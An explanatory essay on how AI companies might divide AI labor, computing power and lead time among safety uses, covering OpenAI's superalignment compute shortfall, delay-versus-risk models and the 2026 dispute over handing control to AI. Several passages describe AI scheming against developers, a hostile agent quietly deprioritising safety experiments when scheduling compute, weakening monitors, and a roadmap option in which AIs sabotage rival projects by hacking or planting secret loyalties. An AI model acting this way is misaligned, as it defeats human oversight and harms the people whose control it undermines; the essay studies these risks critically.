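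Human attention is also limited. Suppose a company has 50 researchers who can each check four results a day, while its agents produce 2,000 a day. The company can rely on only 200 of those results, and doubling the number of agents would only add more unchecked ones. The AI 2040 roadmap predicts a similar limit near the handoff. Even if people could control smarter AIs at that point, they might not get more research from them, because they would have to hold the work back until they understood it.

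Lead time, meaning the months before a rival catches up, is the hardest of the three to replace. A company can buy more chips and hire more reviewers, but it can't get those months back once it has used them.

The best choice of work depends on whether a company runs out of chips, reviewers or time first. A company short of chips should compare uses by the good each does per chip. A company short of reviewers should compare them by the good each does per hour of human checking, which favors formal proofs because a computer can check them. A company short of time should favor work it can finish before the handoff.

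### The basic rule and where it fails

Economists' standard rule for dividing a scarce resource is to keep moving it to wherever one more unit would do more good, until one more unit would do equal good everywhere. Suppose a company has 100 units of AI labor, and each unit added to a use brings less benefit than the one before. With *n* units, alignment research is worth 12√*n* and risk evaluation is worth 6√*n*. Putting everything into alignment research yields 120. Giving it 80 units and evaluation 20 yields about 134, and one more unit would then add about 0.67 in either place. Alignment research gets four times as much labor because it is twice as valuable at any given size. Carlsmith can therefore be right to rank alignment research first even if a company should also put some AI labor into other work.

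The rule fails for projects that are worthless until finished, because it assumes that a little more labor always does a little more good. If a treaty monitor takes 60 units of labor and has received 40, the fortieth unit has achieved nothing so far. A manager who follows the rule will move it elsewhere, although 20 more units would produce a working monitor. With 100 units and two such monitors to build, an even split finishes neither and wastes all the labor. For such projects, the manager has to compare whole plans and give each project either all the labor it needs or none.

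Some work can't be split among many agents. Thirty agents can each search a different program for flaws, but they can't finish a month of experiments in one day if each experiment depends on the result of the last. Adding agents soon stops speeding up such work, so the company should start it early, even when other jobs look more urgent.

The rule is also easy to misapply when uses make each other more valuable. Identifying a dangerous training run does no good if nobody can stop it, and the power to stop runs is of little use without knowing which ones are dangerous. In a company that can do neither, a team working on evaluations and a team working on ways to stop runs could each conclude correctly that its own work would achieve nothing alone. Someone has to judge the two together to see that both are worth funding.

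### Doing research or buying time

Research and time also multiply each other, since extra months are worth nothing if nobody does research in them. A simple model shows how a company might divide its labor between doing research and gaining time.

Suppose the company has a lead of *T* months. It gives a share *x* of its AI labor to safety research and uses the rest to buy time, perhaps by developing ways to verify a treaty. If all its labor went into buying time, it would gain *b* months, and a smaller share would gain proportionally less. The company then has *T* + *b*(1 − *x*) months in total, and its progress, measured in months of research at full effort, is

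*x*(*T* + *b*(1 − *x*)).

With a six-month lead (*T* = 6) and *b* = 12, the results are:

| Share of labor doing research | Months available | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 6.48 |
| 75% | 9 | 6.75 |
| 50% | 12 | 6 |
| 25% | 15 | 3.75 |

The best share is the one at which a small change in *x* no longer alters progress, which happens when *T* + *b* − 2*bx* = 0. Solving for *x* gives (*T* + *b*)/(2*b*), which is 18/24, or 0.75, in this case. With this share, the company does an eighth more research than it would by putting all its labor into research.

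A company should use some of its labor to buy time only if *b*, the time all its labor could buy, is greater than *T*, the lead it already has. Moving the first 1% of labor away from research loses the equivalent of 1% of *T* and gains almost 1% of *b*. If all the company's labor could buy 12 months, it should buy some time if its lead is six months, but not if its lead is 12 months. Research should always get at least half the labor, however large *b* is.

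The exact split matters less than the estimate of *b*. If *b* is 12, giving research any share between 50% and 100% does better than research alone. But a company that gives research 75% will do worse than research alone if *b* is less than 8. If the other 25% adds no time at all, the company's progress falls from 6 to 4.5, a loss twice as large as the gain it hoped for.

### What the model leaves out

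The model assumes that each unit of labor gains the same amount of time, but the first few units may gain much more than the rest. For example, a company may already have evidence of danger that it only needs to write up for a government. Suppose the time gained grows with the square root of the labor, and using all the labor would add six months to a six-month lead. Using a ninth of the labor this way then adds two months and raises progress from 6 to about 7.1, even though the earlier condition implies that trying to gain time isn't worthwhile.

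The model also treats every month as equally useful, but months gained at the end of a lead come when AI is most capable. If research goes twice as fast in those months, buying time is worthwhile once *b* is more than half of *T*. However, extra months also give thieves and hidden projects longer to work, and AI may not become good at the most direct ways of buying time until the lead is nearly over.

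Average progress can be a poor guide when research is useful only if it reaches a certain point. Suppose an attempt to win a treaty has an even chance of success. At full effort, success would gain 24 months and failure none, so the average is still 12. A company that spends a quarter of its labor on the attempt ends up with either 9 months of progress or 4.5. If making the next model safe takes 5.5 months of research, the company would have succeeded by spending all its labor on research, but now it fails half the time. If it takes 8 months, research alone is certain to fail, while the treaty attempt gives the company an even chance.

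Finally, the model includes only two uses of labor, leaving out defense and risk evaluation. It also treats as fixed the amount of labor the company sets aside for building stronger models, which may matter more than how the company divides the rest.

### How the cost of safety changes as AI improves

A "safety tax" is the resources needed to keep a technology safe, relative to those needed to make it more capable. In *Safety tax functions* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt treats it as varying with the technology's capability. Some problems are nearly "once-and-done". After engineers learned to build with fire-resistant materials, they could use the same solution in much larger buildings. Other problems are "ongoing", such as computer security, where each advance opens new ways to attack. Many problems are a mixture, needing a lot of safety work at first and a smaller amount forever afterward.

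He expects the tax to rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level. The peak matters most to a company that budgets a fixed percentage for safety. Suppose that staying safe takes $1 billion of safety work by the time a company has spent $10 billion on capabilities, $40 billion by the time it has spent $100 billion, and $100 billion by the time it has spent $1 trillion. The tax is 10%, then 40%, then 10% again. A company that always spends 20% as much on safety as on capabilities is safe at the first and last points, but at the second it has done only half the safety work it needs. It would have to do extra safety work in advance or slow down near the peak.

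Cotton-Barratt thinks the risk from AI will probably peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as able as people have few ways to overpower everyone, and by the time AI is far beyond human ability, researchers may have learned to build it safely. In between, AI may automate capabilities research well before safety research. If AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, as in Greenblatt's estimate with the exponent of 0.6, a company has to move more labor into safety to keep the same balance between the two. A company that starts with a tenth as much labor on safety as on capabilities would need almost three tenths as much by the time AI has made capabilities labor fifteen times as fast.

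These curves also depend on how much risk people will accept, and nobody knows where they lie for AI. A budget that seems enough to limit the risk to 1% might leave it at 20%. Safety could also cost less than it seems to, because not every task needs the same protection. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* suggests keeping expensive, specialized agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry a catastrophic risk. If such an agent costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, using it for 1% of tasks raises total costs by only 9%. A company could probably bear that even if its rivals took no such precautions. Picking out the right 1% is difficult because a harmful project can consist of steps that each look routine.

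### Two plans for dividing the effort

In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), Joshua Clymer offers rules of thumb for a developer that cares only about preventing a takeover by AI or by a small group of people. Like Karnofsky, he calls the developer Magma. Magma has to decide how fast to advance capabilities, how much to prepare for future dangers instead of addressing present ones, and how to divide its effort between kinds of safety work.

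Until AI makes AI software research about three times as fast, Clymer would have Magma advance capabilities almost as fast as it can, with safety work slowing it by no more than about 5%. That limit allows safety work about 5% of the company's chips if progress is proportional to computing power, or nearly 10% if progress grows only with the square root of computing power. Clymer admits that the strategy sounds reckless, but he reasons that early models pose little extreme risk, while stronger ones bring Magma better AI labor, more money and more influence.

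Magma would spend most of its safety resources on preparation, choosing measures by how much safety they add for the resources they use, whether other developers could use them too, and how much they gain from an early start. The three kinds of work that rank highest are raising awareness of the risks, preparing to get safety research out of AI, and preparing security strong enough to resist the most capable governments. Defending the outside world ranks lower because Clymer thinks it gains less from an early start. An AI that could defend against a superhuman attacker would have to be about as strong as the attacker, and could probably work out how to apply its own abilities.

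The main reason to prepare for AI researchers is the amount of work they could do. If AI makes safety research ten times as fast for eight months, it will produce more than six years' worth of ordinary research in that time. But Clymer believes that much of this labor would be wasted if it arrived suddenly, because few people have thought hard about how to judge the results. A year spent now on better ways to judge safety research could therefore be worth far more than a year spent on the research itself.

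After the threefold point, Clymer's advice depends on Magma's position. Magma should always choose a coordinated pause if one is plausible. Otherwise, it should keep going if it is among the leaders. If a rival is about to leave it far behind, it should stop advancing and spend everything on safety and advocacy while it still has some influence. One commenter doubts that anyone would notice if a company that wasn't leading did this, and guesses there is about a 15% chance that the important players would listen if the leader stopped and explained why. Clymer holds this part only weakly, and much of it depends on how governments would react.

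The threefold point may already have arrived. Clymer expected overall AI progress to be perhaps 1.5 times faster at that point, and in October METR estimated a speedup of about 2 times for Anthropic, or 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. If so, the leading companies are at the stage where Clymer thinks slowing down starts to make sense.

The AI 2040 roadmap also puts safety research first once AI is very useful. Buying time becomes a high priority when AI can do it directly, and preparing for the handoff takes more of the effort as it gets closer. The roadmap suggests how to divide one important kind of safety research, the study of models that resemble an AI secretly working against its developers. Its low-confidence guess is that half the value comes from models that developed such behavior more or less naturally, a third from models that share only some abstract feature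 with it, and a sixth from models that researchers trained to act that way. It expects researchers to shift toward whichever kind looks most promising.

The company also has to divide its lead time. According to the roadmap, it should use most of the lead for the pause but keep some for afterward, so that the AIs in charge don't have to rush when they build their successors. Signs that the AIs are scheming would justify a longer pause, and faster rivals would justify a shorter one. In a desperate situation, the company might even stop early on guarding against scheming and put the labor into preparing the handoff, gambling that its AIs are honest.

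Both plans delay most of the spending until AI can make the best use of it. This is efficient if the company does then use the labor for safety, but by that time stronger models will also be worth more to the company.

### What OpenAI promised and what its team received

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it announced its superalignment team and pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Less than a year later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that. He relied on about six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

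The team got its chips through an ordinary budget that OpenAI revised every quarter. When it asked for extra capacity between budgets, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published some research, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

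Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted in November 2023 to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Another said it dated from the team's beginning. The sources thought Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win the team its share, so that share depended heavily on his standing in the company.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later investigated OpenAI for the New Yorker (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026). According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker put the team's share of computing power at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

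The wording of the pledge made it hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubles it each year, for a four-year total of 1,500. Twenty units a year would be about 5% of that total, and five units a year would be a little over 1%. On the third reading, the 1% to 2% that the New Yorker reported would have kept the pledge up to that point, but OpenAI dissolved the team before its first year was over, so the team never reached the year in which most of the computing power was due.

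The small share may have been reasonable. The team had only about 25 people, who may not have been able to use a fifth of OpenAI's chips well, and research teams usually ask for more than they get. But by these accounts the team had ambitious experiments it could not run, which suggests that more chips would have produced more safety research. OpenAI judged privately whether those chips would do more good there than elsewhere in the company.

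Holding back a model doesn't move AI labor to safety work unless someone also decides to assign it there. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August 2026, most of the freed computing power went to work on other models.

### Who makes the decision?

For now, a few executives at each company decide how much computing power safety gets, often as part of a routine budget. Forethought therefore recommends building support among company leaders and government officials before AI automates most research, so that protective uses are among the first to get large amounts of computing power. Greenblatt also stresses the role of companies' staff and leaders, and recommends working mainly to advance Plan C and Plan D, in which a small safety team gets limited computing power from a company that offers little support.

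Competition reduces the share of AI labor and computing power that goes to safety. *Ten people on the inside* describes a standard of caution so strict that the total risk from AI would be minimal if every developer met it, but predicts that developers probably won't meet it because their rivals put too much pressure on them. If a company moves a fifth of its chips to safety, it alone loses their use for other work, while everyone shares the benefit.

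A government could reduce this pressure by requiring every developer to devote a minimum share of its resources to safety. Officials would have to define what counts as safety work, since work that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell. Tech Brew reports that Altman told the New Yorker OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Under a loosely written rule, companies could count almost anything as safety-adjacent. Officials would also need to specify which total the share is calculated from, how much is due each year, and who can check compliance.

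As AI agents take over running experiments, they may also decide which ones get chips first. A hostile agent could then delay safety research without falsifying any results, by repeatedly ranking other work as more urgent. People could catch this by setting safety research's share of computing power themselves and comparing it with what the agents actually used for that research.

Carlsmith says that to use the sweet spot, developers have to reach it, stay there as long as possible, get useful safety work out of their models, and then do a great deal of that work. The last step requires adequate investment, and a shortage of time and political will is among his most serious practical worries. OpenAI's experience supports his concern, since the company fell far short of a target it had chosen itself. Forethought hopes that automation could turn alignment from a problem nobody can solve in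 time into one that mainly takes enough computing power. But the outcome would then depend on the same kind of budget decisions that repeatedly went against OpenAI's superalignment team.

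## Can early AI bring lasting safety, or only buy time?

Even a company that gave a fifth of its chips to safety might only make the next few years less dangerous. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) sets a more demanding goal, existential security, which humanity reaches when existential risk is low and stays low. Early AI could plausibly help lower the risk, but whether it can help keep it low depends on how the risk changes from year to year.

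### When the risks add up

Humanity survives a period only if it survives every year of it. If the risk of catastrophe in year *t* is *r*ₜ, the chance of surviving *n* years is

(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*ₙ).

As long as no single year makes catastrophe certain, this product stays above some positive number forever if and only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total.

If the risk is a constant 1% a year, the yearly risks add up without limit. The chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. Over longer periods it approaches zero. If the risk is instead 1% a year for the first decade and halves every decade after that, the yearly risks add up to only 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 percentage points, and the chance of surviving for all time is about 82%.

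For safety to last, the yearly risk has to fall fast enough that its sum over all future years stays finite. If the risk were 1% a year in the first decade, then a half, a third and a quarter of that in the next three decades, and so on, it would keep falling forever, but the sum would still grow without limit. Humanity would have less than an even chance of lasting 6,000 years.

Nobody can check an infinite sum in advance. A society with a constant risk of 0.001% a year would fail the test, yet last 100,000 years on average, which most people would gladly accept. The arithmetic is more useful for comparing temporary help with lasting help. Suppose AI halves the risk for one decade only. If the risk would otherwise stay at 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century rises only from 37% to 38%, and the chance of surviving forever is still zero. If the risk would otherwise start at 1% a year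 and halve every decade, the same help raises the chance of surviving forever from 82% to 86%. AI that instead made the risk halve every five years would raise it from 82% to 90%.

So temporary help can have permanent value, but only if something else is bringing the risk down.

### Which uses could have lasting effects?

Each of the five categories can lower risk for a while, and each could change its long-run course under some condition.

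| Category | Temporary effect | What would make the effect last |
|---|---|---|
| Safety progress | A method makes one generation of AI safe | The method keeps working on stronger AI, or the AI makes its own successors safe |
| Risk evaluation | A test exposes one dangerous model | Evaluators improve as fast as models do, and someone has to act on their findings |
| Capability restraint | A cap holds while governments enforce it | The agreement survives new governments, better algorithms and cheaper chips |
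| Defense | A patch or a mask blocks today's attacks | Stronger attackers can't get around the protection |
| Civilizational competence | Good advice prevents one mistake | Institutions keep getting better at handling new dangers |

Restraint is the clearest case of buying time, because the danger returns when enforcement ends. Defense can sometimes remove a particular danger for good, as when vaccination wiped out smallpox in the wild. But the defenses people can build now may not stop an AI far more capable than humans.

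Civilizational competence has the widest reach because it would help with dangers nobody has foreseen, including any that come after superintelligence. But AI may change institutions too slowly for this to matter in time. Most plans rely on safety progress for a lasting effect, because AI that reliably made its successors safe would keep lowering the risk after people could no longer do the work themselves.

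### What is a year of delay worth?

Ord separates state risks, which last as long as humanity remains in some condition, from transition risks, which come from going through a change. Nuclear war is a state risk as long as countries keep the weapons, while building superintelligence is a transition risk. Delay can make the transition safer, but it also exposes people to the state risks for longer.

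Carlsmith estimates how much another year of delay must reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so a person's average risk of death is about 0.75% a year. He also assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. That is about 10% a century, a little above Ord's estimate of 6%. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year of delay must lower the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on which risk one counts. He thinks safety work could easily achieve this for years, though perhaps not for decades.

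How long to delay superintelligence depends on which dangers of waiting one counts, as an invented example shows. Suppose superintelligence would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if built today, and each year of safety work removes a quarter of the remaining risk. The first year removes 5 percentage points, the seventh 0.9 and the eighth 0.7. Someone who counts only ordinary deaths, at 0.75% a year, should stop waiting after seven years, when the risk is about 2.7%. Someone who counts only threats to civilization, at 0.1% a year, should wait 14 years.

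In this calculation, how fast the danger falls matters more than how large it is. If AI doubled the speed of safety work, the person who counts ordinary deaths would stop waiting after five years instead of seven, and the remaining risk would be 1.1% instead of 2.7%. If safety work made no progress, they would gain nothing by waiting, though a high enough risk might be a reason never to build superintelligence.

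The state risks can also change during the delay. Carlsmith worries that AI weaker than superintelligence could make biological attacks easier, making each extra year more dangerous. But such AI could also reduce these dangers. Vaccines and secure software, for example, would make waiting safer even if they could never stop a superintelligence. Carlsmith also criticizes advocates who would keep a pause until somebody proves that AI is safe, because once the risk from AI is low and falling slowly, other dangers may grow faster than safety improves.

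*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the same two kinds of risk and finds that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent from superintelligence. It also finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk, because it could persuade such actors to go ahead with deployment.

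### Bostrom's case for short delays

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers only the interests of people now alive. It compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation avoids the risk of dying in surgery but will soon die of the disease. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

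His simplest model compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If it keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

If safety work reduces the danger over time, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years. The best delay is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because very fast improvement soon makes the danger small, and waiting achieves little if safety hardly improves.

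He also expects safety work to go fastest just after the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its abilities. In many versions of the model, the best policy is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This policy resembles the argument for saving delays until AI reaches the sweet spot, but his pause comes later, when the AI may already be too dangerous to use.

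The 97% figure depends on treating 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Some of his later models account for this reluctance, and in those the best wait is longer. Carlsmith also objects that 40 remaining years implies a 2.5% yearly risk of death, which he considers much too high. In the invented example, that rate would cut the best delay from seven years to three.

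The largest omission from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is future generations. If they count, extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive, and a delay of a few decades is a relatively small loss. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that, on that view, even very long delays could be best if they reduce existential risk. In the discussion of the paper, he told a critic that he would not, all things considered, endorse a view that leaves out future generations, but thought it worth examining as one part of a fuller ethics. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

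The paper gives a valid reason not to delay forever, which is that delay leads to deaths. But it is a poor guide to existential security, which concerns everyone who might ever live.

### Handing over to AI

People have to use any time that early AI buys to reach some safer condition. The AI 2040 roadmap mainly proposes handing control to AIs. This would bring lasting safety if the first AIs in charge were in what Greenblatt calls a "basin of good deference", meaning that they were aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are better in all three respects, which then do the same.

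Risks compound over generations of AI as they do over years. Suppose the first AIs have a 5% chance of building an unsafe successor, and that chance halves with each generation. The chance that every generation is safe is then about 90%. If the risk instead stayed at 5%, the chance that every generation is safe would fall below half after 14 generations. Those 14 generations might take only a few years if AI does the research.

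Safe successors are not enough if a rival builds an unsafe superintelligence. The roadmap sketches four ways in which the AIs in charge might prevent that:

- **Sharing a solution:** they find an alignment method that works at any level of ability and give it to every competitor.
- **Outracing everyone:** they stay so far ahead that no competitor can threaten them.
- **Regulation:** they persuade governments to stop other developers or make them use the safe method.
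- **Sabotage:** they disable rival projects by hacking them or planting secret loyalties in their models, or even help the company take over the world.

Sharing a safety method with rivals is by far the best option for everyone else, because it doesn't require one project to dominate. But it works only if rivals can adopt the method without giving up much. Outracing them is also difficult if safety takes a lot of extra time and resources, because only the careful project has to spend them. Regulation requires governments that can still enforce their decisions. Sabotage might prevent extinction, but it could also give the company permanent control over everyone, which many people consider an existential catastrophe in itself.

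Greenblatt and Larsen recommend handing control to AIs once they are trustworthy and capable enough, because they would then manage the danger faster and better than people could. They expect companies to handle the handoff badly by increasing capabilities too quickly while insisting on keeping people in the loop. People would eventually become too slow to follow what was happening, and the AIs would be in charge without anyone having decided to put them there. A planned handoff seems safer, but it still requires people to judge the AIs' wisdom before trusting them with decisions that may be irreversible.

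The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes his proposal, in which people would use AI to monitor other AI, and aligned systems would stay far enough ahead to keep misaligned ones from endangering the world. Barak thinks the current path leads to a quick loss of control. Progress would have to stay below some maximum speed, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce that limit.

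### Renewing restraint at every level

Carlsmith would apply restraint again at each level of AI ability, requiring new evidence of safety before every step. He rejects the idea of a single pause in which researchers solve alignment, after which the race resumes.

This restraint could bring lasting safety without a final solution to alignment, but the total risk stays finite only if each permitted step is much safer than the last or the steps eventually stop. Evaluators would have to judge stronger systems at every level, and the restraint would have to work on everyone. Better algorithms would help hidden projects catch up with a paused leader, so Carlsmith suggests limits on computing power that become stricter over time. Research on algorithms is much harder to detect than computing power, and he compares the problem to the treaty banning biological weapons, which had no effective way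 to check compliance and which the Soviet Union violated for years with a huge weapons program.

Another form of restraint is to stop AI development at a chosen point. In 2025, Anthony Aguirre argued against building AI that combines generality, autonomy and high ability, and for building "tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. Carlsmith agrees that such tools could provide some of the benefits of AI that has all three, but expects people to lose more than Aguirre hopes. He thinks any permanent ban would be hard to sustain and potentially dangerous, because it would need permanent enforcement. He also thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake.

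Attempts at restraint can backfire. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and reject a later one that they need. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects, and a temporary pause could become a permanent ban.

Some support for pacing AI development now comes from the companies building it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that in September, leaders of frontier AI companies called for pacing, with evaluators inside the companies as a first step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI might need limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

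### Enhancing human minds

The plan that Yudkowsky and Soares favor would use the time to produce people intelligent enough to solve alignment. This would be slow because researchers would have to develop a way to enhance biological brains, create the enhanced people, and then wait for them to do the work. AI could shorten the research, but there would be few enhanced people, and they would still think at biological speed. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade.

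Whole brain emulation would avoid some of these delays, because developers could copy an emulated person and run the copies faster than a biological brain. The emulation would have to be accurate enough to keep the person's abilities and motives. Carlsmith cites a 2025 estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem. He thinks the technology is still far off, although recent studies suggest a map of a brain's connections may be enough to recover some of its behavior. Even the roadmap's guess of three to five years relies on help from powerful AI.

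Early AI might be trustworthy enough for this research before it is trustworthy enough for a handoff. The roadmap suggests making AIs that aren't scheming against people and then having them work on enhancement. These AIs wouldn't need the wisdom to manage the world's future, because people would still make the hard judgments, eventually with enhanced minds.

This would bring lasting safety only if the restraint held for the whole project and the enhanced minds remained trustworthy. Carlsmith notes that many reasons to fear power-seeking AI also apply to enhanced minds, since more able people with somewhat different values could seek power too. The treatment of emulated people would raise serious moral questions. The enhanced researchers would probably still have to align AI at some point.

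*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, applies a related test to brain emulation. Promoting emulation makes more sense for people who doubt that anyone can solve the control problem. It makes less sense for people who fear that partial knowledge of the brain will produce dangerous AI before a faithful emulation exists, or who worry about a second transition, from emulations to superintelligent AI. Two dangerous transitions could be worse than one unless the first made the second much safer.

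### The case for each answer

One argument that early AI can only buy time is that each protection is built for a certain level of threat. A monitor, patch or adviser may be useless against AI built five years later, and better algorithms and cheaper chips weaken any limit on development. None of the ways out is enough by itself. A handoff needs AI whose alignment survives every later improvement, renewed restraint needs governments to keep choosing it, and enhancement may need more than a decade of restraint. If researchers don't solve alignment, everything else only postpones the danger. The delay would still be worth a great deal to people who live through the extra years, and it would give researchers more chances to solve alignment.

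The opposing case is that no single protection has to last. In the safety feedback loop, each set of protections lets people safely use stronger AI to build the next set. If each round removes a constant share of the yearly risk, as in the example where it halves every decade, the total risk over all future years is finite even if nobody ever finds a final solution. People already keep drinking water safe through this kind of renewal, by maintaining pipes and testing for new contaminants.

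The second case explains well how lasting safety could come about, but it depends on each round being safer than the last. The evidence so far gives little assurance of that. Defenders have become much faster at finding software flaws, but AISI found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are getting weaker. For now, the claim that early AI can buy time is better supported. Early AI could make safety last only if protections keep improving at least as fast as the systems they must contain.

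### The November 2026 dispute

In autumn 2026 the idea of a handoff became a public controversy. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI increasingly runs governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he called this a "silent consensus" that people share because they think it inevitable rather than good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quoted someone at a large AI company who disliked the prospect of permanent rule by AI but saw no alternative to it once superintelligence exists, and who feared human extinction more.

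*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, November 25, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that refusing becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI can prevent disasters better than any person. Supporters compare the handover to letting self-driving cars replace human drivers once the cars are safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had recently spoken in favor of keeping people in charge.

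Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Mills had quoted him saying in February that society should turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though Amodei had also said people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei's reply (Constantin 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

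Castro splits the dispute into two questions, whether machines should govern people and whether they should do more work on their own. A self-driving car clearly raises only the second, since the passenger still chooses the destination. The roadmap's handoff is much harder to classify. Managing AI development is formally a job inside one company, but whoever does it would help decide how powerful later systems become and what they are for, so an executive could sincerely oppose government by AI and still follow a plan that leads to it.

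Mowshowitz finds Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements and suspects that much of the criticism comes from OpenAI, a competitor. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects more broadly that nobody voted for building machines to replace people.

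Public consent affects safety as well as fairness. Williams describes handover as extremely unpopular, and Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, has said that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, not robots. If a company handed control to AIs against most people's wishes, a later government might try to take it back. The AIs would then have to either give up work that only they could do safely or resist the government, and alignment research is supposed to prevent that kind of resistance.

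*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly representing humanity, independent of companies and governments, should decide how fast AI advances. Its decisions would have more legitimacy than those of a few executives, but companies and governments would have to agree to follow them. Mowshowitz complains that most AI leaders reject a handover without having a better plan. The only alternative he knows of that seems no worse is not building superintelligence.
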